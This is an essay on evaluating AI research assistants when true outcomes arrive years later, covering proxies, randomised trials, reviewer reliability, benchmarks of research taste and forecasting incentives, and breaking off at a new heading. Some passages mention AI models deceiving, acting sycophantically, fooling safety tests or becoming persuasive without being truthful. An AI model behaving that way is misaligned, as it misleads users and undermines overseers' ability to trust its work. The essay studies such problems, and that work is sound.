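# Evaluating AI research tools when the true outcomes arrive years later

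## Why research tools must be judged before their results are known

An epistemic tool is one meant to help people reach truer or better-supported beliefs. AI research assistants are epistemic tools that use AI to do or support parts of research, such as proposing, criticising, planning or running experiments. Evaluating an assistant means finding out whether people do better research with it than they would have without it. This is difficult mainly because developers revise these tools every few weeks, while it can take years to learn whether a piece of research was right or whether anyone could build on it.

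Medicine has faced the same delay for decades, since a trial of a heart drug may need years to show whether patients live longer. Large online platforms face it when they change a product and want to know whether people will still be using it next year. Both have tested methods for deciding sooner. It matters a good deal whether those methods also work for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that a leading proposal for aligning far more capable AI is to have AI agents do a growing share of that research. People would then rely on the agents' work long before they knew how good it was.

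### What the tools do

Epistemic tools range from modest to ambitious. *Design Sketches*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a tool that shows a small card of context beside a questionable claim on a web page, but only where a large consensus of readers would find the card helpful. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists more ambitious roles that AI systems may come to fill, including scientists who design and run their own experiments, forecasters, and archivists who decide which knowledge stays easy to find.

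AI companies already use AI research assistants heavily. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI sorted that work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in all six between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

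The agents are improving quickly at the tasks people hand over. OpenAI estimated that in October they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement.

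For its September figures, OpenAI scored only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth" outcome, meaning a fact, independent of anyone's opinion, that it could check the work against. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. This is a sensible way to count, but success rates of this kind cover only the part of research where one can soon tell success from failure.

### Quick feedback and slow feedback

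Coding is the clearest case of quick feedback. A programmer writes tests that the software must pass, an AI agent writes the software, and the tests pass or fail within seconds or minutes. Someone improving a coding agent can run the old and new versions on a thousand such tasks and count the passes. The same results can also be used to train the underlying model. Tests miss some problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, but they give the developer a usable answer on the same day.

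Suppose a tool advises a researcher which of two projects to pursue. After six months of work, the project's outcome may not show whether the advice was good, because well-chosen projects often fail, and even if this one succeeds, the project nobody ran might have done better. Tools that criticise research have a similar problem. When a researcher changes an experiment's design in response to a tool's criticism, it may not become clear whether the criticism was correct until another group tries to repeat the work, which may never happen.

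Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that building technology typically has better empirical feedback loops than understanding and predicting the world. Understanding is also harder to model precisely, draws on messier evidence from more fields, and is more exposed to political bias. The article notes exceptions to each of these differences.

Bowkis and colleagues make a finer distinction, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree about it. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy. People label pictures of buses without trouble, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. The difficult tasks are the fuzzy ones on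 which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among them, since it requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the whole is broad enough.

They also argue that alignment research has more of these tasks than capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. A capabilities researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will act against its developers' intentions once it is in use, but cannot safely test this by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm. The researcher therefore studies stand-ins, such as the model's behaviour in staged tests, its internal signals, or weaker models that are safe to experiment on. How much a result on a stand-in reveals about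 the powerful model's behaviour in use is itself a fuzzy question.

Some alignment research can be scored quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). They chose these faults partly because benchmarks already existed for many such faults. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw.

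Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the best AI method did better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' best method was the top of roughly 150. The result does suggest that where a good benchmark exists, alignment research can be improved in much the same way as coding. Someone still has to decide which faults matter and whether the benchmarks capture them, since a 30-minute training run cannot determine either.

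### Ground truth as a bottleneck

If feedback is what makes tools good, its absence should matter more as everything else gets easier. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) makes roughly this argument. It holds that two years earlier, the main limit on epistemic tools was the quality of the underlying AI models. Now the limit is increasingly development effort, since people could build several very useful tools with today's models but have not. AI is taking over more of the development work, so anyone with enough computing power may soon be able to buy as much of that effort as they like. Other things will then limit the tools, and Forethought names computing power itself, people's willingness to adopt and trust the tools, and ground truth.

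To make progress, developers need some signal of what "good" means. If automated development produces a hundred variants of a research assistant in a week, they are of little use to a developer who cannot tell which is best. People can provide that signal by labelling and demonstrating good work, or human developers can make the design choices themselves. But Forethought argues that human judgement becomes disproportionately expensive as the rest of the process is automated.

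This problem is harder to manage for conceptual research tools than for forecasting tools. A forecast event either happens or doesn't, so developers can score the forecasts, and a good forecaster builds up a record that outsiders can check. Conceptual research might instead produce a new distinction that clears up a confused debate, and Forethought asks what makes such a distinction clarifying and not merely satisfying. People judge this poorly in the moment, so a tool trained on what they find helpful could become more persuasive without becoming more truthful, an example of the wider danger of optimising for the wrong thing.

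Forethought mentions a case between these two only in a footnote: questions whose ground truth is well defined but hard to get at, such as very long-run forecasts. A forecast about 2060 has a clear right answer that nobody can look up yet, whereas conceptual research lacks an agreed standard for judging answers. Choosing alignment projects involves some of both problems. Finding out whether an experiment's finding holds up is mostly a matter of waiting, but waiting does not settle whether the finding was useful, because that depends partly on what one means by useful.

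Forethought also concedes that most tools can probably become fairly useful without anyone solving the ground-truth problem, because the underlying models already make generally sensible judgements. The problem arises when developers try to make the tools very good. This seems right. Developers can tell without a three-year study that an assistant is helping when it spots a missing control group. It is harder to choose later between two versions that both seem sensible and differ too little for the developers' impressions to be much of a guide.

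Forethought reasons about where bottlenecks will move but offers no measurements to support its argument. OpenAI's experience is consistent with the argument, since success on checkable tasks doubled while researchers kept complaining about judgement. But the same thing would happen if judgement were just a skill that arrives a little later, with better models. Telling these explanations apart would require a way to measure judgement.

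### How an experiment would answer the question

In an invented example, a team supplies an AI assistant to 200 alignment researchers. The assistant suggests projects, criticises plans and runs some of the experiments. The team revises it every six weeks. The long-run outcome the team cares about is whether competent judges find each project sound and useful three years after it began.

The team could measure the assistant's effect with a randomised experiment, drawing lots to give it to 100 of the 200 researchers. The two groups would then be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to record. If a later difference between them is larger than chance would produce, it is due to the assistant. Comparing researchers who use the assistant a lot with those who hardly use it would be misleading, because keen users may differ from the others in ambition, seniority or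 the kind of problem they work on.

The experiment estimates the treatment effect, which is the average difference in an outcome caused by giving people the tool instead of the alternative. If Y(1) is how a researcher's project would turn out with the assistant and Y(0) is how it would turn out without it, the treatment effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all the researchers. Nobody observes both values for the same person, but random assignment lets the team estimate the average from the difference between the groups. If each researcher does one project, and the judges approve 55 of the 100 projects done with the assistant and 45 of the 100 done without it, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. With groups this small, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24 points, so even after three years the team could not rule out slight harm from the assistant.

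A proxy is a short-term measure used in place of the long-run outcome. Medical researchers call it a surrogate endpoint and use blood pressure, for example, in place of later strokes. The team might ask outside reviewers to score each researcher's project plan after six weeks. The scores would arrive in time to act on, but they would measure only the plans. An assistant that improved the writing but not the ideas would raise the scores without improving the research. The team therefore needs evidence that when a proxy improves, the outcome does too. A team with several proxies can combine them into a single prediction of the outcome, called a surrogate index.

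In a long-run holdout, the team waits for the long-term outcomes. It withholds the change from a randomly chosen group for months or years and gives it to everyone else. Here, 20 researchers could work without the assistant for three years while the other 180 receive every revision. Comparing the two groups measures the lasting effect of the assistant and all its revisions together, but it cannot show which revision helped.

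### Three clocks

Each version of the assistant lasts six weeks, a project takes perhaps six months, and judges give their verdict on the project three years after it starts. A researcher who starts with version 1 will finish with version 5, and the team will be releasing version 27 when the verdict arrives. The team will have made 26 release decisions without any verdicts to guide them, and the first verdict will be on work done with a mix of five versions that nobody uses any more.

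Keeping the assistant unchanged for three years would give a clearer result, but one of mostly historical interest. According to figures reported by The Rundown AI, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks that take two to four hours doubled in seven months, about the length of one project in the example.

The wait may also be longer than three years. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. It took Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity eighteen years later, in 1905, to make the field give it up. Bowkis and colleagues use the case to show that whole fields can misjudge what is worth believing, and that science recovers by repeated trial and correction. They doubt that alignment researchers can count on such a recovery, because they might learn of their mistake when a system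 they had declared safe fails and causes harm.

So the team will judge its assistant early, whatever it thinks of the evidence, because it has to decide whether to release each version. Measures of activity are the easiest to collect. In its November follow-up, OpenAI tracked outputs including lines of code changed and experiments run, alongside an index of model capability. The company had warned in September that such counts are hard to interpret because their relationship to research progress is uncertain. The team needs to know whether anything it can measure in six weeks or six months would help it choose the versions that produce sounder and more useful research three years on, and how often it would choose wrongly.

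## Defining the long-run outcome and who will judge it

The team in the running example wants research that is "sound and useful", which is too vague to measure. The team has to define the phrase before choosing a proxy, because a proxy may track one meaning of "useful" and miss another. Suppose the assistant's users collect more citations than the comparison group, but fewer of their findings replicate. A team that had not chosen between these measures in advance could call the result a success or a failure, and would be tempted to call it a success.

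*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that automate research, proposes five dimensions for judging their output: novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance. "Quality" is too broad a term because a careful study of a trivial question is valid but has no impact. For alignment research, the practical candidates for the long-run outcome are replication, use by AI developers, dead ends avoided, citations, and experts' retrospective judgments.

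### Replication, use and dead ends

The most direct test of soundness is replication, in which another group repeats the experiment and checks whether it gets the same result. This might take days for a short training run, like the 30-minute ones in Chen and colleagues' study, but many findings never get a replication attempt. Researchers prefer to repeat results that are famous, surprising or cheap to check, so the findings they pick are a skewed sample. The team could avoid this bias by drawing projects at random and paying for the replications itself. Even then, replication wouldn't show whether a result was important, since trivial results replicate too. Alignment experiments are also often about a particular model, which its developer may have withdrawn three years later. Repeating the work on a newer model tests whether the finding generalises rather than whether it was right.

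If a developer uses a method to train or test its production models, someone with money at stake found the method worth adopting. Adoption may take months or many years. But developers also adopt methods because they are cheap or fit the existing code, and they don't always disclose what they use. Some valuable results also give developers nothing to adopt. For instance, a demonstration that models can fool a popular safety test mainly gives developers a reason to stop relying on that test.

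Avoided dead ends are even harder to count. An assistant may save a researcher six months by advising against a hopeless project, but then nobody sees the project fail. *AutoResearch AI* lists rejecting weak directions among the things current systems do poorly, so the team would want to know whether a revised assistant does it better. The team could randomly select some of the projects the assistant advises against and have people carry them out. This would be informative, but also expensive and unpopular. A cheaper option is to count good work per researcher instead of per project. Users who avoid dead ends should produce more good work than the comparison group in the same time, although the count will not show which advice helped.

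### Citations and reviewers' scores

Citations are easy to collect and exist for most papers. They show that other researchers found a use for a paper, or at least a reason to mention it. The first ones arrive within months, but the count takes years to stabilize.

Citation counts are also fairly predictable. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts. They used 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations. The best model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training, and on 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after the training data ended.

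"Scientific taste" here is close to what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing before its results are known. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations summed over all future years, and their tests give some idea of what this choice of outcome rewards. Without further training, their model picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs and the one with higher peer-review scores in 88.5%. They take this as evidence that the model learned something general about scientific value. It could equally have learned to spot fashionable topics and attractive abstracts, which would help it predict citations, online attention and review scores. The gains from training persisted when they compared papers linked to the same author or on similar topics, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.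 However, none of the tests can show whether the model favors papers because their claims are true or only because they are appealing.

Citation counts taken after a few years also miss papers recognised late, which bibliometricians call "sleeping beauties". The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen that drew attention to quantum entanglement received most of its citations more than half a century later. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which could matter a good deal in alignment because a paper about a failure that appears only in more capable systems may have few readers until those systems exist.

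Reviewers' scores arrive much sooner, and the best evidence on them comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Their *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, and only 22 were on both lists. That is about twice the overlap expected by chance, but a rerun would still have replaced roughly half the accepted papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment and again found that about half the accepted list would have changed.

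Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. Some of this gap may be a statistical artefact, because accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. Still, the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones.

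The reviewers' scores and the citation counts clearly differ, and a proxy that predicts one may be useless for predicting the other. These figures don't prove the reviewers wrong, since they were scoring rigour as well as importance, and citations may be a worse guide to both than the reviewers' scores.

### Experts looking back

Experts who judge a project some years later can weigh everything learned since, including replications, citations and uses that were never published. The team can also choose when to ask them. Hindsight can bias their judgment, because a choice that worked out looks more obvious than it was. Reputation and fashion can also bias it.

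Alignment researchers already have a delayed review of this sort on LessWrong, an online forum where they publish much of their informal work. Each year, members nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which were most valuable. By then the posts are roughly one to two years old, so some of the initial excitement has worn off. The delay helps with Forethought's worry about distinctions that satisfy readers without clarifying anything.

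The LessWrong review has serious gaps as an outcome measure for a trial. It covers posts rather than projects, and posts without enough nominations are never fully evaluated. Voters are self-selected and can see who wrote each post and how popular it was at the time, and many belong to the same intellectual community as the writers. The team could wait before judging and collect written reviews, as LessWrong does, but it would need judges who assess every project, including forgotten ones.

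Those judges will disagree. After correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half of the variation in the NeurIPS scores to opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. Such noise makes real effects harder to detect. If each verdict has the same probability *e* of being wrong, whether the project is good or bad, a true difference *d* between the groups will appear on average as (1 − 2*e*)*d*. With one verdict in four wrong, an assistant that raised the share of good projects by 20 percentage points would seem to raise it by 10, which a trial of 200 researchers cannot reliably distinguish from zero. Adding judges reduces this problem, but each additional judge helps less than the one before.

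AI judges would be cheaper. Tong and colleagues used three language models to rate research ideas that another of their models proposed, but nobody carried out those ideas, so the ratings remain untested. Forethought describes the underlying difficulty as a regress, in which someone has to make sure that errors in the first AI judge shrink rather than compound as later systems build on its judgements.

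### Outcomes that may never arrive

Some alignment research aims at systems far more capable than today's. We may not learn whether a method works on them for decades, or we may learn only through a disaster. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that rewards also fail as incentives if a disaster is what reveals the answer, because experts have little reason to care about a reward due after a catastrophe.

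Short-run accuracy gave little help in deciding whose view of long-term risk to trust in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) who took part. Their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-term risks to humanity were.

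Reciprocal scoring is one attempt to reward careful answers anyway. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the procedure:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into separate teams.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organiser pays more for predictions closer to that median.

If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict that team's answer is to do the same. But other stable outcomes exist. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number for pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, or all copy the first figure they find online, and none would gain by deviating. They will settle on the careful answer if they know that one of them will research the question carefully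 regardless, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on ten short-term questions, with 1,284 online participants. One group earned prizes for matching the real outcomes, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third was not rewarded for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both were more accurate than the third. Lehmann objects that participants had an easier task than they would under the proposed method, because they had good reason to think the superforecasters were close to the truth. Two teams of equals guessing each other's answers would not have that reason to trust the answers they are trying to match.

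A second study did use two teams, each of about a dozen skilled forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change US deaths from COVID-19. The teams' rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. Only their forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and those were far too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

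Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, offer a more elaborate scheme:

1. Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. When it closes, the organiser treats the last forecast as if it were the truth.
4. The last few participants receive a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else according to how far they moved the forecast towards the final one.

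If the final forecast is *r*, a participant who moves the probability from *p* to *q* earns *r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). Moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 earns about 0.16 if the final forecast is 0.7 and loses about 0.16 if it is 0.3. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, which removes the reward for everyone giving the same low-effort answer.

A single misleading report has little influence on the result, because the final forecaster has seen a good deal of information that arrived after it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then each participant's best choice, provided the others are honest. The proof assumes that participants reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and each hold information that is independent of the others' information once the true answer is fixed. The last assumption looks doubtful for alignment, where researchers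 mostly extrapolate from the same experiments on the same few models. Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests of the scheme.

Both methods reveal, at best, what informed people expect other informed people to conclude. Nineteenth-century physicists predicting one another's views on the aether would have agreed closely and been rewarded, even though they were wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes applying reciprocal scoring to how insightful an explanation is and how much a measure would reduce a risk. Those questions are close to asking whether alignment research is useful. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for eliciting beliefs that nobody can check, and found the evidence too weak to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business.

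Lehmann also describes a simpler arrangement. Rewards for accuracy still work even if there is only a chance that someone will check the answer. The team can therefore ask judges to forecast whether each project's main result would replicate, then repeat a few randomly chosen projects and pay the judges for their accuracy on those.

### The team's written definition

The team should write its definition down before it draws lots for the assistant. A workable version would be:

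- Measure: each researcher's work in the six months after the draw counts as one project. It succeeds if most judges answer yes to two questions. Is the main claim still credible? Has anyone outside the project made a better research or development decision because of it? Ruling out a direction counts. Whether the work would hold for far more capable systems is a separate question, which the team records as opinion and leaves out of the measure.
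- Date: three years after the draw for every project. The team repeats the exercise at six years to catch work that the field recognised late.
- Judges: five for each project, drawn by lot from qualified researchers who had no part in the project or the assistant. They answer separately, before any discussion, and also forecast replication. The team then replicates 20 projects chosen at random.
- Blinding: an editor removes names and any mention of the assistant, and rewrites each summary in a standard format so that polished prose earns no credit. Judges also guess which group each project came from. If they guess much better than chance, the team reports that alongside the result.
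- Abandoned projects: every researcher stays in the count. Suppose the assistant persuades 20 of its 100 users to give up and they start nothing else, while each group ends with 45 successes. Leaving out the abandoned projects would show 56% success against 45%, for the same amount of good research. If a researcher starts a replacement within the six months, the judges assess that instead. Otherwise the project counts as a failure, unless the researcher's written account of why it stopped passes the same two questions.

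## Choosing short-term measures and checking what they measure

With its definition written, the team knows what it will measure in three years. It still needs something to measure in six weeks or six months. The usual candidates are:

| Short-term measure | How soon it arrives | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings of proposals | Weeks | What researchers think of a plan before anyone carries it out |
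| AI ratings of proposals | Minutes | The score a language model gives the same plan |
| Self-reported speed or usefulness | Days | Users' impressions of their own work |
| Benchmark scores | Hours | How well the assistant does on set problems |
| Writing quality | Minutes | How clear or sophisticated the text is |
| Early replication | Weeks to months | Whether another group gets the same result |

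Early replication comes closest to the team's outcome, but it is practical only for cheap experiments. For most projects, the team must rely on someone's opinion or on an indirect sign of quality.

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives much the same answer, for instance when two raters give a plan similar scores. It is valid if it tracks what the evaluator cares about. A plan's word count is a perfectly reliable measure but almost certainly an invalid one. Reliability is easier to check because the team can do it before knowing how any project turned out.

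### How far experts agree about proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how far experienced researchers agree about proposals for AI safety research, a field that includes alignment. TASTE, short for The AI Safety Taste Evaluation, is a benchmark for AI models, but a benchmark needs an answer key, and here the key had to come from people. Baig and colleagues built it in four steps:

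1. They collected 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked backwards from these to questions that might have prompted them. After adding questions of their own and filtering the set, they had 45.
2. The same model wrote new proposals in answer to the questions, 135 in all.
3. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, rated the proposals. Four of them worked on each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence in their ratings.
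4. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair talked through its disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores.

The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and rate a proposal and another four to discuss it.

Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher in one pair preferred the same proposal as the researchers in the other pair. Before discussion they agreed 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. It seems to have helped where researchers were strongly confident, since agreement on those judgments was 59% before discussion and 68% after. The two pairs never discussed the proposals with each other, so the 68% cannot be explained by people giving way to a partner, but it comes from only 65 comparisons.

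Transcripts of the discussions help explain why agreement was so low. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases or how future AI systems would behave. More discussion may not settle these disagreements, since the proposed research is often meant to establish those facts. In another 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently.

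For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had rated both with strong confidence after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate human agreement, they drew each proposal's score at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the answer. The higher score matched the answer key 77% of the time. A more conventional comparison, using only cases where one other researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% agreement but covered just 50 of the 92 pairs.

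These filters make sense for an answer key, but the team cannot apply them to its trial because it has to score the plans of all 200 researchers, including plans that nobody feels confident about. It should probably expect agreement nearer to 53% than to 77%. But real plans may differ more in quality than proposals polished by one model, which would make the real plans easier to rank.

### What noise does to a correlation

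One measure of reliability is the correlation between two raters' scores, which is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from what the raters have in common. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in NeurIPS reviewers' scores came from opinions other reviewers did not share, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.5.

Averaging several raters' scores increases reliability. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.4, the average of four raters has reliability 1.6/2.2, or about 0.73.

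Noise in a proxy also weakens its correlation with the outcome, multiplying it by the square root of the proxy's reliability. Suppose noise-free ratings of plans would have a correlation of 0.5 with success three years later, and a single rater has a reliability of 0.4. With one rater per plan, the team will see a correlation of 0.5 × √0.4 = 0.32, and with four it will see 0.43. Adding more raters can bring the correlation closer to 0.5 but not above it. Noise in the judgments of success lowers it further. If five judges decide on success and each has a reliability of 0.4, their combined reliability is 0.77, and the 0.43 falls to 0.37. A team that finds a weak correlation therefore has to work out how much of the weakness is due to the proxy and how much to having too few raters.

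In a randomised experiment, this kind of noise does not bias the difference between the groups' average scores, but it does increase the number of researchers needed. That number is proportional to one divided by the reliability. With one rater per plan, the team needs 2.5 times as many researchers as it would with noise-free ratings, and with four raters it needs about 1.4 times as many. Adding raters is usually cheaper than recruiting more alignment researchers.

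TASTE suggests that 0.4 could be optimistic. If scores follow a bell curve, two raters agree on which of two proposals is better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the reliability. A reliability of 0.4 would give 63% agreement. The 53% that Baig and colleagues observed before discussion corresponds to a reliability of only 0.09, which would require about 26 raters to reach a reliability of 0.73. The estimate is rough. If the true agreement rate were 58%, reliability would be 0.25 and eight raters would be enough. The team should run a small pilot to measure its raters' reliability before it sets the size of the trial.

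### AI models as raters

If expert ratings are noisy and expensive, a language model can instead rate every plan within minutes, and do so again for each new version of the assistant. TASTE tests whether such ratings would match experts' preferences.

In August 2026, the models that Baig and colleagues tested chose the researchers' preferred proposal between 41% and 60% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more before answering. Each score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

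Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Evaluators can correct faults like these by hiding the question or averaging over both orders, so 60% may understate what a well-designed AI rater could do. The researchers also had the advantage of having discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone.

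Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. The lowest score was 41%. With 92 pairs, a score that low can be due to luck, so it does not show that the model tended to prefer what the researchers rejected.

These scores are less clear as a measure of research judgment, because the TASTE labels record expert preferences rather than how the research turned out. Suppose the researchers had picked the better project in 70% of the pairs. A model that always picked the better project would then score 70%, while a model that had learned the researchers' habits could score higher. A low score shows that a model is a poor substitute for these ten researchers, which is useful to know if the team wants to replace its human raters. To find out whether the model or the researchers judge better,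 someone would have to compare both with known results.

AI ratings may also be skewed in ways that average scores hide. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) describes earlier work in which AI reviewers of papers concentrated on technical validity and paid less attention to novelty than expert reviewers did. That earlier work also found that AI judges' performance varied considerably from task to task, so a judge that agrees well with people on one kind of document may not do so on another.

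Models do far better at a different skill that is also called taste. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave each model a fixed research problem and let it design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The model read the results and designed the next experiment, until it ran out of compute or time. Sherburn scored taste as efficiency, so a model that matched an expert's result with half the experimental compute scored twice as high as the expert. Across eight tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

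This is compatible with the TASTE results. Sherburn's models worked on a problem somebody else had chosen, and they could learn from one experiment before designing the next. Baig and colleagues asked which project was worth starting, when there were no results to learn from. An assistant could get much better at running experiments without giving better advice about which ones matter, so the team should not rely on a benchmark's name to tell them what it measures.

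The choice of measure can also change the apparent rate of progress. Sherburn's efficiency measure shows progress speeding up, from a doubling every 14 months to one about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores on the same tasks show a doubling every 14.6 months, with no change in trend.

### Proposals before and after the work

Averaging ratings from more people reduces random noise but cannot remove a mistake that all the raters share. The best evidence that ratings of research proposals contain such mistakes comes from an experiment in which people carried out the proposals.

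In an earlier study, experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than ideas written by human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from that study to carry out. An AI agent had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. All the ideas were in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the papers and code.

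| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures before anyone carried out the projects, by statistically significant margins, but lower on all four afterwards. With 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that the AI ideas were worse. However, their early lead disappeared, as their scores fell significantly more than those of human ideas on every measure.

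An evaluator using proposal ratings to choose between the two sources would have credited the AI agent with an overall gain of 0.8 points, but about three months later the best estimate was a loss of about 0.6 points.

Reviewers' comments suggest why the early ratings were wrong. Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Those who saw results noticed that some methods barely beat a simple alternative, and they found missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had overlooked. Some AI proposals also included plans that were hard to carry out. In one, native speakers and cultural experts were to judge a model's answers, which reviewers had found exciting. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the paper for lacking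 human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

Si and colleagues also checked whether ideas with higher early scores did better later. The correlation for overall scores was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. The correlation for excitement among AI ideas was −0.32. Noise would push any true correlation towards zero, and samples of 24 and 19 leave wide margins of error. The early scores may therefore have had some modest predictive value, but these figures don't justify using them to choose projects.

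The AI agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and today's models may write proposals that hold up better. The ideas were also limited to new ways of prompting language models, and the "after" scores were still reviewers' opinions of short papers, given years before the long-run outcomes could be known. But the same kind of error could arise in the team's trial. If an assistant is good at describing research that would be exciting if it worked, reviewers will give its plans higher ratings whether or not the research works.

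### Believed speed and measured speed

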